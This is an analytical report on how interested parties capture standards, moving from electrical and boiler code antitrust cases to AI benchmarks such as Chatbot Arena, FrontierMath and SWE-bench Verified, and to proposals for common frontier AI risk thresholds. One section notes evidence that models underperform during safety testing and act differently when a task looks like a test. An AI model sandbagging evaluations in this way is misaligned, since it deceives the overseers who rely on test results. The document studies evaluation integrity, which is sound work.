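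The Second Circuit cited earlier cases involving fire officials, ventilation standards and specifications for pipes, in several of which the defendants avoided liability by claiming Noerr immunity. In July 1970 the Department of Justice (1970) had already sued ASME and the national board of boiler inspectors, alleging that their boiler rules unreasonably restrained imports. That suit was still open when Hardin wrote his reply. The *Final Judgment* (1972) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ended it by consent, without a trial or any admission of wrongdoing.

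Surveys of firms can answer the broader question of whether standards tend to hold back innovation. *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) used German data from the Community Innovation Survey, in which European firms report on their innovation activities. It estimated how formal standards and government regulation affect innovation efficiency, roughly what a firm achieves for what it spends on innovation, and whether the effect depends on how uncertain the firm's market is.

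| | Formal standards | Government regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Low market uncertainty | Lower innovation efficiency | Higher innovation efficiency |
| High market uncertainty | Higher innovation efficiency | Lower innovation efficiency |

Capture is part of their explanation. In a settled market, established firms know which rules would suit them and can steer a standards committee towards those rules. In an uncertain market, regulators know too little to write good rules, but a committee can draw on what firms have learned, so its standards can spread knowledge and help innovators.

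The two court cases fit the first half of this pattern. Steel conduit and float cut-offs were mature products with established producers, and each faced a challenger with a new product. The NFPA's expert panel fits the second half, because it changed its mind after examining Carlon's evidence and recommended the new product.

Frontier AI changes so quickly that it probably belongs among the uncertain markets, where the German results favour standards. The danger would then grow as the technology settles and the leading developers learn which tests suit them. This inference is tentative at best, because the German results come from surveys, and firms that face more standards may differ in other ways. The results also concern formal standards across many industries, and they measure innovation efficiency, not product safety.

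### What the usual safeguards would have stopped

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the bodies that write standards, including the NFPA, but writes none itself. Its *Essential Requirements* set out the procedures these bodies must follow. A body has to announce its work, invite public comment, consider objections and answer them in writing, and offer an appeal. It must also seek a balance of interests in the group that votes on the text. No interest category should make up more than one third of that group for safety standards, or a majority for other standards.

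This balance rule is flexible. ANSI calls the one-third limit a "historical" criterion. A body that exceeds it must try to recruit members from other groups, unless ANSI has approved a different definition of balance.

| Safeguard | Plastic conduit | Boiler device |
|---|---|---|
| One-third limit | Failed. It applied to the expert panel, not to the annual meeting. | Irrelevant, because nobody voted on the reply. |
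| Public comment | Failed. Members had already commented, and Allied outvoted them. | Would probably have worked. Hydrolevel could have explained the mounting height before ASME replied. |
| Written answers to objections | Little use. Allied's recruits voted without giving reasons that anyone could answer. | Useful if Hydrolevel had known of the inquiry in time to object. |
| Appeal | Failed. The board looked for a broken rule and found none. | Helped little. It came a year late, and James was by then the chairman. |
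| Antitrust liability | Compensation, eight years after the vote. | Liability, eleven years after the letter. |

Extending the one-third limit to the annual meeting would not have saved Carlon either, because the steel companies' 230 votes were only 29 percent of the 784 cast. They won because about 160 other people, some of whom may have worried about toxic smoke, voted the same way. A six-month waiting period for new members would have done more, since nobody who joined after the panel approved the proposal in December could have voted in May. The NFPA changed its rules after the vote to prevent a repetition.

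The boiler case shows a weakness in balance rules, which sort people by the interest they appear to represent. James worked for a manufacturer and Hardin for an insurer, so a committee applying such a rule would have put them in different categories and counted Hardin as a check on James. But the two had drafted the inquiry together. ASME also treated its volunteers as individuals who did not represent their employers, although James's employer stood to gain from the answer. A committee can satisfy a balance rule and still decide in favour of one company if its members conceal whom they are helping.

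The remedy for hidden ties is disclosure and a rule that people with a stake in a question may not answer it. ASME could have required anyone sending an inquiry to name everyone who had helped write it, and could have had a second person check every unofficial reply. On an AI standards committee, an independent laboratory that earns most of its income from one developer would probably count as a third-party evaluator. The other members would need to know about that income to judge its vote. The committee should also publish questions about what the standard means, because a private reply about whether a test must include agents, for instance, could change the standard's scope without a vote.

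Appeals work best when somebody has broken a procedure. EC&M's *NEC survives ANSI appeal* describes a later dispute over plastic tubing in the same electrical code, in which one participant argued that an expert panel need not give technical or comprehensive reasons for its decisions. The NFPA answered that it had strictly followed its regulations, which ANSI had approved. Such an appeal can show that a committee followed its rules, but not that the rules would stop a company like Allied.

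Antitrust liability is the strongest of these safeguards because it covers even conduct that stays within the rules, but it is also the slowest. An AI developer excluded by a biased test could be several generations of models behind before a court ruled in its favour.

Liability may also discourage useful participation. Allied argued that the threat of triple damages would keep companies from contributing safety research that only they have a reason to pay for. Congress accepted part of this concern in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which limits a standards body's liability to actual damages if it notifies the antitrust agencies of its work. This limit does not cover companies that take part in the body's work, so a firm that packed a meeting today would still risk triple damages.

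## Developers' influence over shared AI benchmarks

The bodies behind the electrical and boiler codes had committees, votes and appeals. Three AI benchmarks became common reference points without any of these: the mathematics test FrontierMath, the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. No law required their use, but developers quoted the scores when announcing new models. All three mainly measure what a model can do, so developers want high scores on them, whereas they would usually prefer low scores on a test for dangerous capabilities.

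### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, stretches the idea of a benchmark because it has no fixed tasks. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Simply counting wins would be unfair, since some models meet stronger opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method that sports statisticians also use, to find the scores that best explain all the votes together. On Arena's scale,

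chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the votes. Two models need never meet, as long as other models connect them. But the method assumes that the votes behind each score are a representative sample.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers broke this assumption. The study covered two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, see the scores and publish only the model they preferred. The researchers traced 27 such variants tested in the first three months of 2025 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

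In April 2025 Meta's new model Maverick rose to second place, which puzzled users who thought it worse than models ranked below it. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* relays a likely explanation, which is that Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the one available to users.

Eight of the 13 people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. Cohere had an interest in the result, but Arena's operators do not deny that private testing took place. They dispute how much it mattered and whether it was unfair.

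### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a developer submits several copies of one model. Its true score is 1200, and each measured score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. (The error margins on Cohere's own scores suggest slightly more than 10.) If the developer publishes only the best result, the expected score is 1200 + 10c, where c depends on the number of copies:

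| Copies tested | c | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1215 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1220 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1222 |

All the copies are equally good, so the extra 20 points from testing 27 of them are luck. Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting one Cohere model twice without telling Arena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the error margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. But a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

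The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the votes and found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. The operators' *Feedback on Figure 7* also objected that the 100-point gain in an earlier version of the simulation depended entirely on how widely the researchers had let the scores vary.

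Much of this disagreement disappears once luck is separated from real differences between variants. Arena's estimate is for identical models, where any gain is luck, but real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, on top of the 10 points of random error, the best of 20 will score about 50 points above the average. About 43 of those points would be a real advantage with Arena's voters, and 7 would be luck. New votes after the release remove the luck but not the real advantage.

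Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the model that wins the most votes on Arena may not be the best for other purposes. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059 although both had rated highly in the company's internal tests. A company that can try 27 versions can see which one Arena's voters prefer, instead of having to guess as a company with a single entry does.

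### Who received the users' questions

Arena also gave developers its users' questions, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, together received 29.7 percent.

Private variants brought in some of this data, but Arena also showed some companies' models more often. Single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34 percent of votes on their busiest days, while Reka's never exceeded 3.3 percent. Arena had also, without notice, almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Developers that ran models on their own servers saw every question those models received, while developers whose models ran on another company's servers could often request only a fifth of the data.

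Arena replied that open models made up 40.9 percent of its leaderboard statistics, and that the critics' figure of 8.8 percent left out models such as Llama. The revised paper puts fully open models at 8.9 percent and open-weight models at 29.7 percent, or 38.6 percent together. The two sides nearly agree on the numbers but differ over which models to call open.

To test whether Arena data helped, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks.

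Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI model, with no human votes. The objection is fair regarding the size of the gain, because nobody can convert a gain on ArenaHard into Arena points. Still, rankings on the two tests correlate closely, and the model improved a lot on one kind of question but little elsewhere, as one would expect if the data teaches a model to do well on Arena in particular. The experiment doesn't show that any large developer trained its models this way.

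### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the rules as they stood on 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules a year later |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Developers get these results privately. |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Not adopted. Any developer may test several if Arena has capacity. |
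| Remove open and proprietary models in equal proportion | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model because it is outdated, or because better models cost less. |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Partly adopted. Models usually have equal chances, but Arena can show new and leading ones more often. |
| List every retired model | Adopted. |

Arena also went further than it had promised on one point. In 2025 it planned to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under the 2026 rules, the score of any model tested anonymously stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A company that launches a model on Arena before its general release must also confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, or lose its place. This requirement would have covered a case like Maverick's.

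These rules make each published score more accurate, but they don't limit how many attempts a company gets. Arena considers the system fair because every developer may use it, and notes that Cohere itself tested nine variants in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But larger companies will usually have more variants to submit. Even without a cap, Arena could publish the number of variants tested beside each score so that readers could account for selection.

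### OpenAI's hidden role in FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its unpublished problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25 percent on the benchmark. A revised version of the FrontierMath paper that same day acknowledged OpenAI's support, which was the first public sign of the company's connection to the benchmark.

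A contractor for Epoch AI drew attention to OpenAI's funding of the benchmark in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The contributing mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email about the problems. Many did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work or would see it. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

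Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see all of them, along with the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else or to disclose OpenAI's involvement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch AI told only some of them. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why the public did not know of its involvement, but only partly explain why the mathematicians did not.

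OpenAI's access to the problems gave it a form of control that no rival had. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Several commenters replied that this agreement was too weak, because a company can raise its score without training on the problems, by running dozens of early versions of a model on them and keeping whichever changes help.

The planned safeguard was a held-out set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, but it was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. In January 2025 Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch AI was still developing the set. He personally believed the score was legitimate but could not vouch for it. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs, and its own results differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing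 power or a different selection of problems.

### What held-out problems can detect

With a held-out set, a tester can compare a model's results on problems the developer has seen with its results on problems the developer has not seen. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

| | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 52% solved | 42% solved |
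| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 25% solved | 55% solved |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions, so there is no sign that OpenAI's access inflated the score. But the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage, because only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 were held out. With so few problems, a gap smaller than about 15 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance.

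A competitor's result is better evidence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place, with 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. Anthropic did this without access to the share of the problems reserved for OpenAI.

Holding problems out does not prevent or fix mistakes in the answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the institute ultimately corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the total. According to a Chinese news report, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected during its own tests. Epoch AI then used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to look for suspicious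 problems and had mathematicians check them.

OpenAI's access to the benchmark's answers helped everybody in this case, but it also gave the company an advantage, because a developer with the answers can dispute questions its model was marked wrong on, while rivals without them cannot. Epoch AI addressed this by auditing the whole benchmark. Scores rose for all models and the rankings changed little, so the corrections do not seem to have favoured OpenAI.

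Tier 4 was useful for only 14 months. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. Astra scored 97.6 percent, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

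AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarizes a study of 60 benchmarks, half of them saturated, in which private test sets gave no robust protection against saturation. This doesn't count against keeping test tasks private, because a private test can also saturate when models really improve. But it does mean that a company's influence over any one benchmark is short-lived, so the company has to fund or help design the next one to stay influential.

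Epoch AI's next test needs no held-out solutions because its problems were unsolved at launch. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected, with software to check each proof. Every model gets one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent, and four other models solved none. Astra solved five with more attempts and larger budgets, which cost over $220,000. Epoch AI published these extra results separately and kept the official score at 3 percent. The same practice would stop a developer from presenting the best of many attempts as a single result.

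### Who retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each of its tasks comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the code from before the bug was fixed, and hidden tests check whether its own fix works. Many of these tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, three people to a task, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it soon became standard in announcements of new models.

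OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and advised other developers to do the same. One reason was that the benchmark still had many faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one task, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the task description, so a correct repair that used another name failed.

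That percentage comes from tasks chosen because a model had struggled with them, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 percent. A model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was already 80.9 percent, which left little further progress to measure.

The other reason was contamination, meaning models had seen tasks or solutions during training. The projects and their repairs are public. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of at least some tasks, and in some cases the exact repair.

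There are grounds for suspicion because OpenAI had selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, audited them, declared the benchmark finished and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. A competitor was at or near the top at the time. Clauday's blog post *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* lists scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro. The audit also began with tasks that OpenAI's own model had failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it would miss tests that let bad repairs pass.

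Dropping the benchmark looks more like a sound correction than capture. OpenAI published evidence against its own models and admitted that its earlier selection of tasks had left many flaws. The tasks are public, so anyone can check them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A change is capture only if it moves the test away from the public interest, and dropping a worn-out measure serves that interest.

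OpenAI also had no power to end the benchmark. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) noted in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the SWE-bench leaderboard had just published a full run of current models. Epoch AI was still maintaining its own version in March. OpenAI had influence because a benchmark loses much of its standing if the leading developers stop quoting it. A committee in charge of a formal standard could take the same evidence from a developer and decide for itself when to replace a test.

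### Re-running a test outside the company

Independent re-runs make scores comparable. Developers had used slightly different subsets of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch AI runs every model on the same 484 tasks. The 16 tasks it leaves out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, so omitting them has little effect.

The harness, the software that gives a model tools and passes on its actions, matters more. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in the company's own harness. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, by the software vendor MindStudio, gives the same model 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard interface. OpenAI says it changed two settings to match real-world use and did not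 target the test. ARC Prize, which operates the benchmark, also ran Astra in more than one set-up, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A simple common harness is reasonable for ranking models, but in a safety test it could hide dangerous abilities, because a model that seems harmless in a basic set-up may do much more with better tools. Developers benefit from a stronger harness on a capability leaderboard and from a weaker one in a test for dangerous abilities. An outside tester that accepts the developer's choice of harness, or always uses the simplest one, could therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

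### When a low score is the good one

Developers can also report selectively to get a low score, for example by measuring the hacking ability of 27 variants and publishing only the lowest result. If the developer releases that variant, its low score may be partly real and partly luck, as on Arena. If it releases a different one, the score may be a poor guide to the product's hacking ability. Requiring developers to name the model before the test and report every run would prevent both problems.

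Held-out tasks stop a developer from training on the exact questions, but a model can still behave differently when a task looks like a test. According to AI Evaluation Digest, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 pointed to evidence of models underperforming during safety testing. New questions in a familiar format might not reveal such underperformance.

Errors in a capability benchmark can also affect safety decisions. OpenAI describes tracking progress in autonomous programming as an important part of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Faulty tests that hold scores down could make a capable model look safer than it is, while contamination that inflates scores could cause a false alarm.

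Developers already publish safety rankings based on their own tests. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared models on an internal benchmark of unsafe behaviour in computer use. Astra scored 2.4 percent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 11.5 percent, where lower is better. OpenAI made the comparison fairer by using a generic harness and leaving out the extra protections its products normally have. But OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, could use the benchmark while developing its models. An outside laboratory with unpublished tasks could test both companies' models without giving either this advantage, provided neither paid for exclusive access to the tasks.

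## Turning company risk thresholds into a common minimum

A test for dangerous abilities is of little use until somebody decides which result is too dangerous. In safety frameworks, each company does this by setting its own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it must strengthen a model's protections. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum for all developers, measured in the same way. The paper lists no frontier developer among its affiliations, but it starts from the companies' own wording, so it is a good test of how much that wording would influence a common standard.

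### What the frameworks share

Twelve developers had published frameworks by the end of 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares all of them. According to METR's counts, as cited by Anterola and colleagues, nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and nine stated how often the company would run tests. All twelve had some accountability mechanism.

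Two frameworks can share an element and still differ greatly in what they commit developers to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it accepts.

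These scores measure what a company promises in writing, not what it does, and nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young industry. Still, the gap between 18 and 54 percent shows that harmonization could either combine each company's best practices or keep only what all of them already accept.

### The thresholds of three companies

The table summarizes the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compare. The wording comes from versions 3.0 and 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and version 2 of OpenAI's.

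| Risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No threshold | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws. Critical: does so against many well-protected systems without human help |
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Help to people with low to medium resources | High: meaningful help to novices |
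| New biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to expert teams | No threshold | Critical: helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or does all the work itself |
| Automated AI research | Double the earlier rate of AI progress | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Two of these policies have newer versions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April and added a new kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels", in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but says the framework still relies too much on internal judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April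 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

Anthropic's main policy probably still lacked a threshold for hacking after the version that Anterola and colleagues examined. Version 2.2 had described hacking as a possible serious risk whose threshold was still unclear, and version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026. The entries for versions 3.1 to 3.3 in Anthropic's public version history (2026) mention no new threshold for hacking. But *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the frameworks change, reports that Anthropic also has a separate compliance document that sorts risks into tiers in four categories. Hacking is probably one of the four, since OpenAI's similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has tiers for it. Anthropic may therefore have a tier for hacking in its compliance document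 but no threshold in its main policy.

### Attempts, success and harm

For crimes that people commit with a model's help, Anterola and colleagues measure danger as expected harm per year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this separately for ten kinds of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to sabotage by states, and try to exclude crime that would happen without AI. They then multiply the result by a release factor, which depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an online interface and 2 for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards. When access is limited to vetted customers, the factor is 0.001 for amateur criminals, who rarely get through identity checks, but 0.09 for state hackers, who can pose as legitimate users.

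Ransomware attacks on large companies make a simple example. These are the paper's assumptions for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year without AI | 50,000 |
| Extra attempts because of the model | 10 percent, or 5,000 |
| Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | 60 percent |
| Damage per successful attack | $4 million |

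With public access, the extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million × 1, or $12 billion a year. The paper compares its results with $1 billion, a figure from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Suppose a standard used $1 billion as its floor and Anthropic offered the model only to vetted customers. Changing nothing except the release factor gives these results:

| Release factor | Expected harm per year | Crosses the floor? |
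|---|---|---|
| 0.009 (the paper's assumption) | $108 million | No |
| 0.05 | $600 million | No |
| 0.10 | $1.2 billion | Yes |

Whoever sets the release factor can therefore decide whether the model crosses the floor, without changing the test or the threshold. The paper's value of 0.009 is an assumption. To measure it instead, an auditor would need to know how often impostors pass the identity checks and how often users get around the safeguards. Much of that information would have to come from the developer.

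The full calculation is also sensitive to the assumed release factors. Across all ten kinds of attack, the paper's totals are $67.9 billion a year for public access and $320 million for vetted access. The vetted total would exceed $1 billion if the real release factors were slightly more than three times the assumed ones.

The 60 percent chance of success is also debatable. It comes from six successes in ten runs of a simulated attack. The paper also estimates the chance by multiplying the probabilities of getting through each phase of an attack, which gives 8.4 percent and would cut the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the difference between the two estimates.

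They also acknowledge other weaknesses. They chose baseline figures to match an external estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, but the actual amount could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They leave out the benefits of AI to defenders. The $1 billion figure in the Californian law refers to a single incident, while their total covers a year of mostly small crimes.

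The paper firmly defends only one dollar result, that the figure for public access to a model like Mythos Preview exceeds $1 billion across the whole range. This does little to distinguish dangerous models from others, because the same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack.

### A floor for hacking based on one test

The paper proposes a floor for hacking based on a test called TLO instead of the dollar figures. A model crosses the floor by completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model released before 2026 had done this. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

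This is harder to dispute than an estimate of damage, and outsiders can run the test themselves. But somebody still has to decide how long the model may work and how many runs it gets. The paper limits the model's work to 100 million tokens, the small units of text a model processes, because models do better when they can use more. Under its proposal, testers would set the number of runs in advance, but the paper doesn't specify a number.

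That number matters a great deal. If a model completes the attack in 5 percent of runs on average, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^(number of runs)

If a model succeeds in 5 percent of runs, the chance of seeing at least one success is 23 percent with five runs, 40 percent with ten and 92 percent with fifty. The paper tries to guard against a lucky run by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method it specifies, a single success always meets that requirement. A developer that wanted to stay below the floor could argue for fewer runs, perhaps by saying that they are too expensive.

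### Why biology has no floor yet

The three companies word their thresholds most similarly for known biological weapons, yet the paper proposes no working minimum there. The formula is the same, with casualties in place of dollars, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can check estimates of how many people would attempt one, how often they would succeed or how many people would be killed.

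The available tests also cover the wrong stages of an attack. Leading models score about 52 percent on a virology test where experts score about 22 percent, but an attacker must also obtain materials, stabilize the weapon and spread it. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the later steps together succeed once in a thousand tries. A model that made planning certain would only double the overall chance of success, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, whereas a model that helped with the later steps might raise it a hundredfold. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a future common minimum to count help with those later steps, for which nobody has yet collected suitable expert estimates.

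The paper suggests a doubling of the chance of success as a possible threshold, a figure it takes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's own trials, experts who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on written protocols, and a later model helped slightly less. The trials were small, outsiders can't repeat them, and the paper identifies no other company that runs them. A common minimum based on them today would take its threshold, method and data from a single frontier developer, so the decision to wait is sensible even though it leaves biology without one.

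### The least demanding wording on automated research

Automated AI research is the use of AI models to improve AI. It could speed up progress and make every other danger harder to control, but nobody can estimate the harm from automated research in casualties or dollars. Anterola and colleagues look instead for a minimum that all three companies have already accepted. Their minimum is AI progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

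The five comes from OpenAI. If "several months" in OpenAI's policy means three, its threshold and Anthropic's produce the same amount of progress beyond the trend:

- **Anthropic:** (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 extra months of progress
- **OpenAI:** (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 extra months of progress

The paper then adopts OpenAI's version as the less demanding of the two, because only a more capable model would trigger it. The two thresholds agree only in this case. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a whole year would gain 36 extra months, three times what Anthropic's threshold requires, and still not cross the common floor. Anthropic's threshold also applies if the company expects a doubling, whereas the floor applies only after the acceleration has happened.

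On an index that combines many benchmarks, for example, Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than a Claude model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. That multiple is well below the common floor but above Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, although that threshold describes a full year of progress and also depends on whether automation plausibly caused the acceleration.

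Anthropic had calculated these scores itself, from benchmarks it had chosen. The paper also notes that a company could slow its measured progress by delaying a release, and that preventing this might require outside audits.

### What a common floor leaves out

The paper's results only partly support the concern that a floor drawn from company policies will omit anything missing from one major company's policy. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, but the paper still found a floor because an outside test existed. All three companies had similar thresholds for known biological weapons, but there was no floor because there was no suitable test. The companies' wording mattered most for automated research, where the paper used the least demanding version as the minimum.

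The objection is strongest for OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that this level cannot currently be harmonized. They sketch higher steps for models that find new flaws or break into well-protected systems, but set no pass mark for these steps.

This gap soon mattered. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release with stronger protections against harmful hacking. The proposed floor would have put Astra in the same class as GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack only twice in ten runs. OpenAI could still apply its own stricter rule, but a regulator relying only on the common floor would have no basis for demanding stronger protections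 for Astra than for GPT-5.5.

### When an auditable floor is an improvement

Supporters could answer that any minimum outsiders can check is better than promises nobody can compare. The two models from April 2026 support this. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High for hacking, introduced safeguards and started a restricted access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy required no response because it had no threshold for hacking. The common minimum would have required stronger safeguards for both. Anthropic says it can still take precautions that its policy doesn't require, but outsiders can't hold it to precautions it hasn't promised.

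A floor could also protect the stricter promises companies have already made. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary, but only while it has a significant lead. If every rival had to meet a common floor, companies would have less reason to use these exceptions. But if the floor were low, they could all weaken their promises to match it and still claim to meet the common standard.

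It is therefore too strong to say that any floor would be an improvement. The floor for hacking would have improved on the policies in force in April 2026. But the floor for automated research could make things worse if regulators accepted it as sufficient, because a company could meet it while promising less than Anthropic already does.

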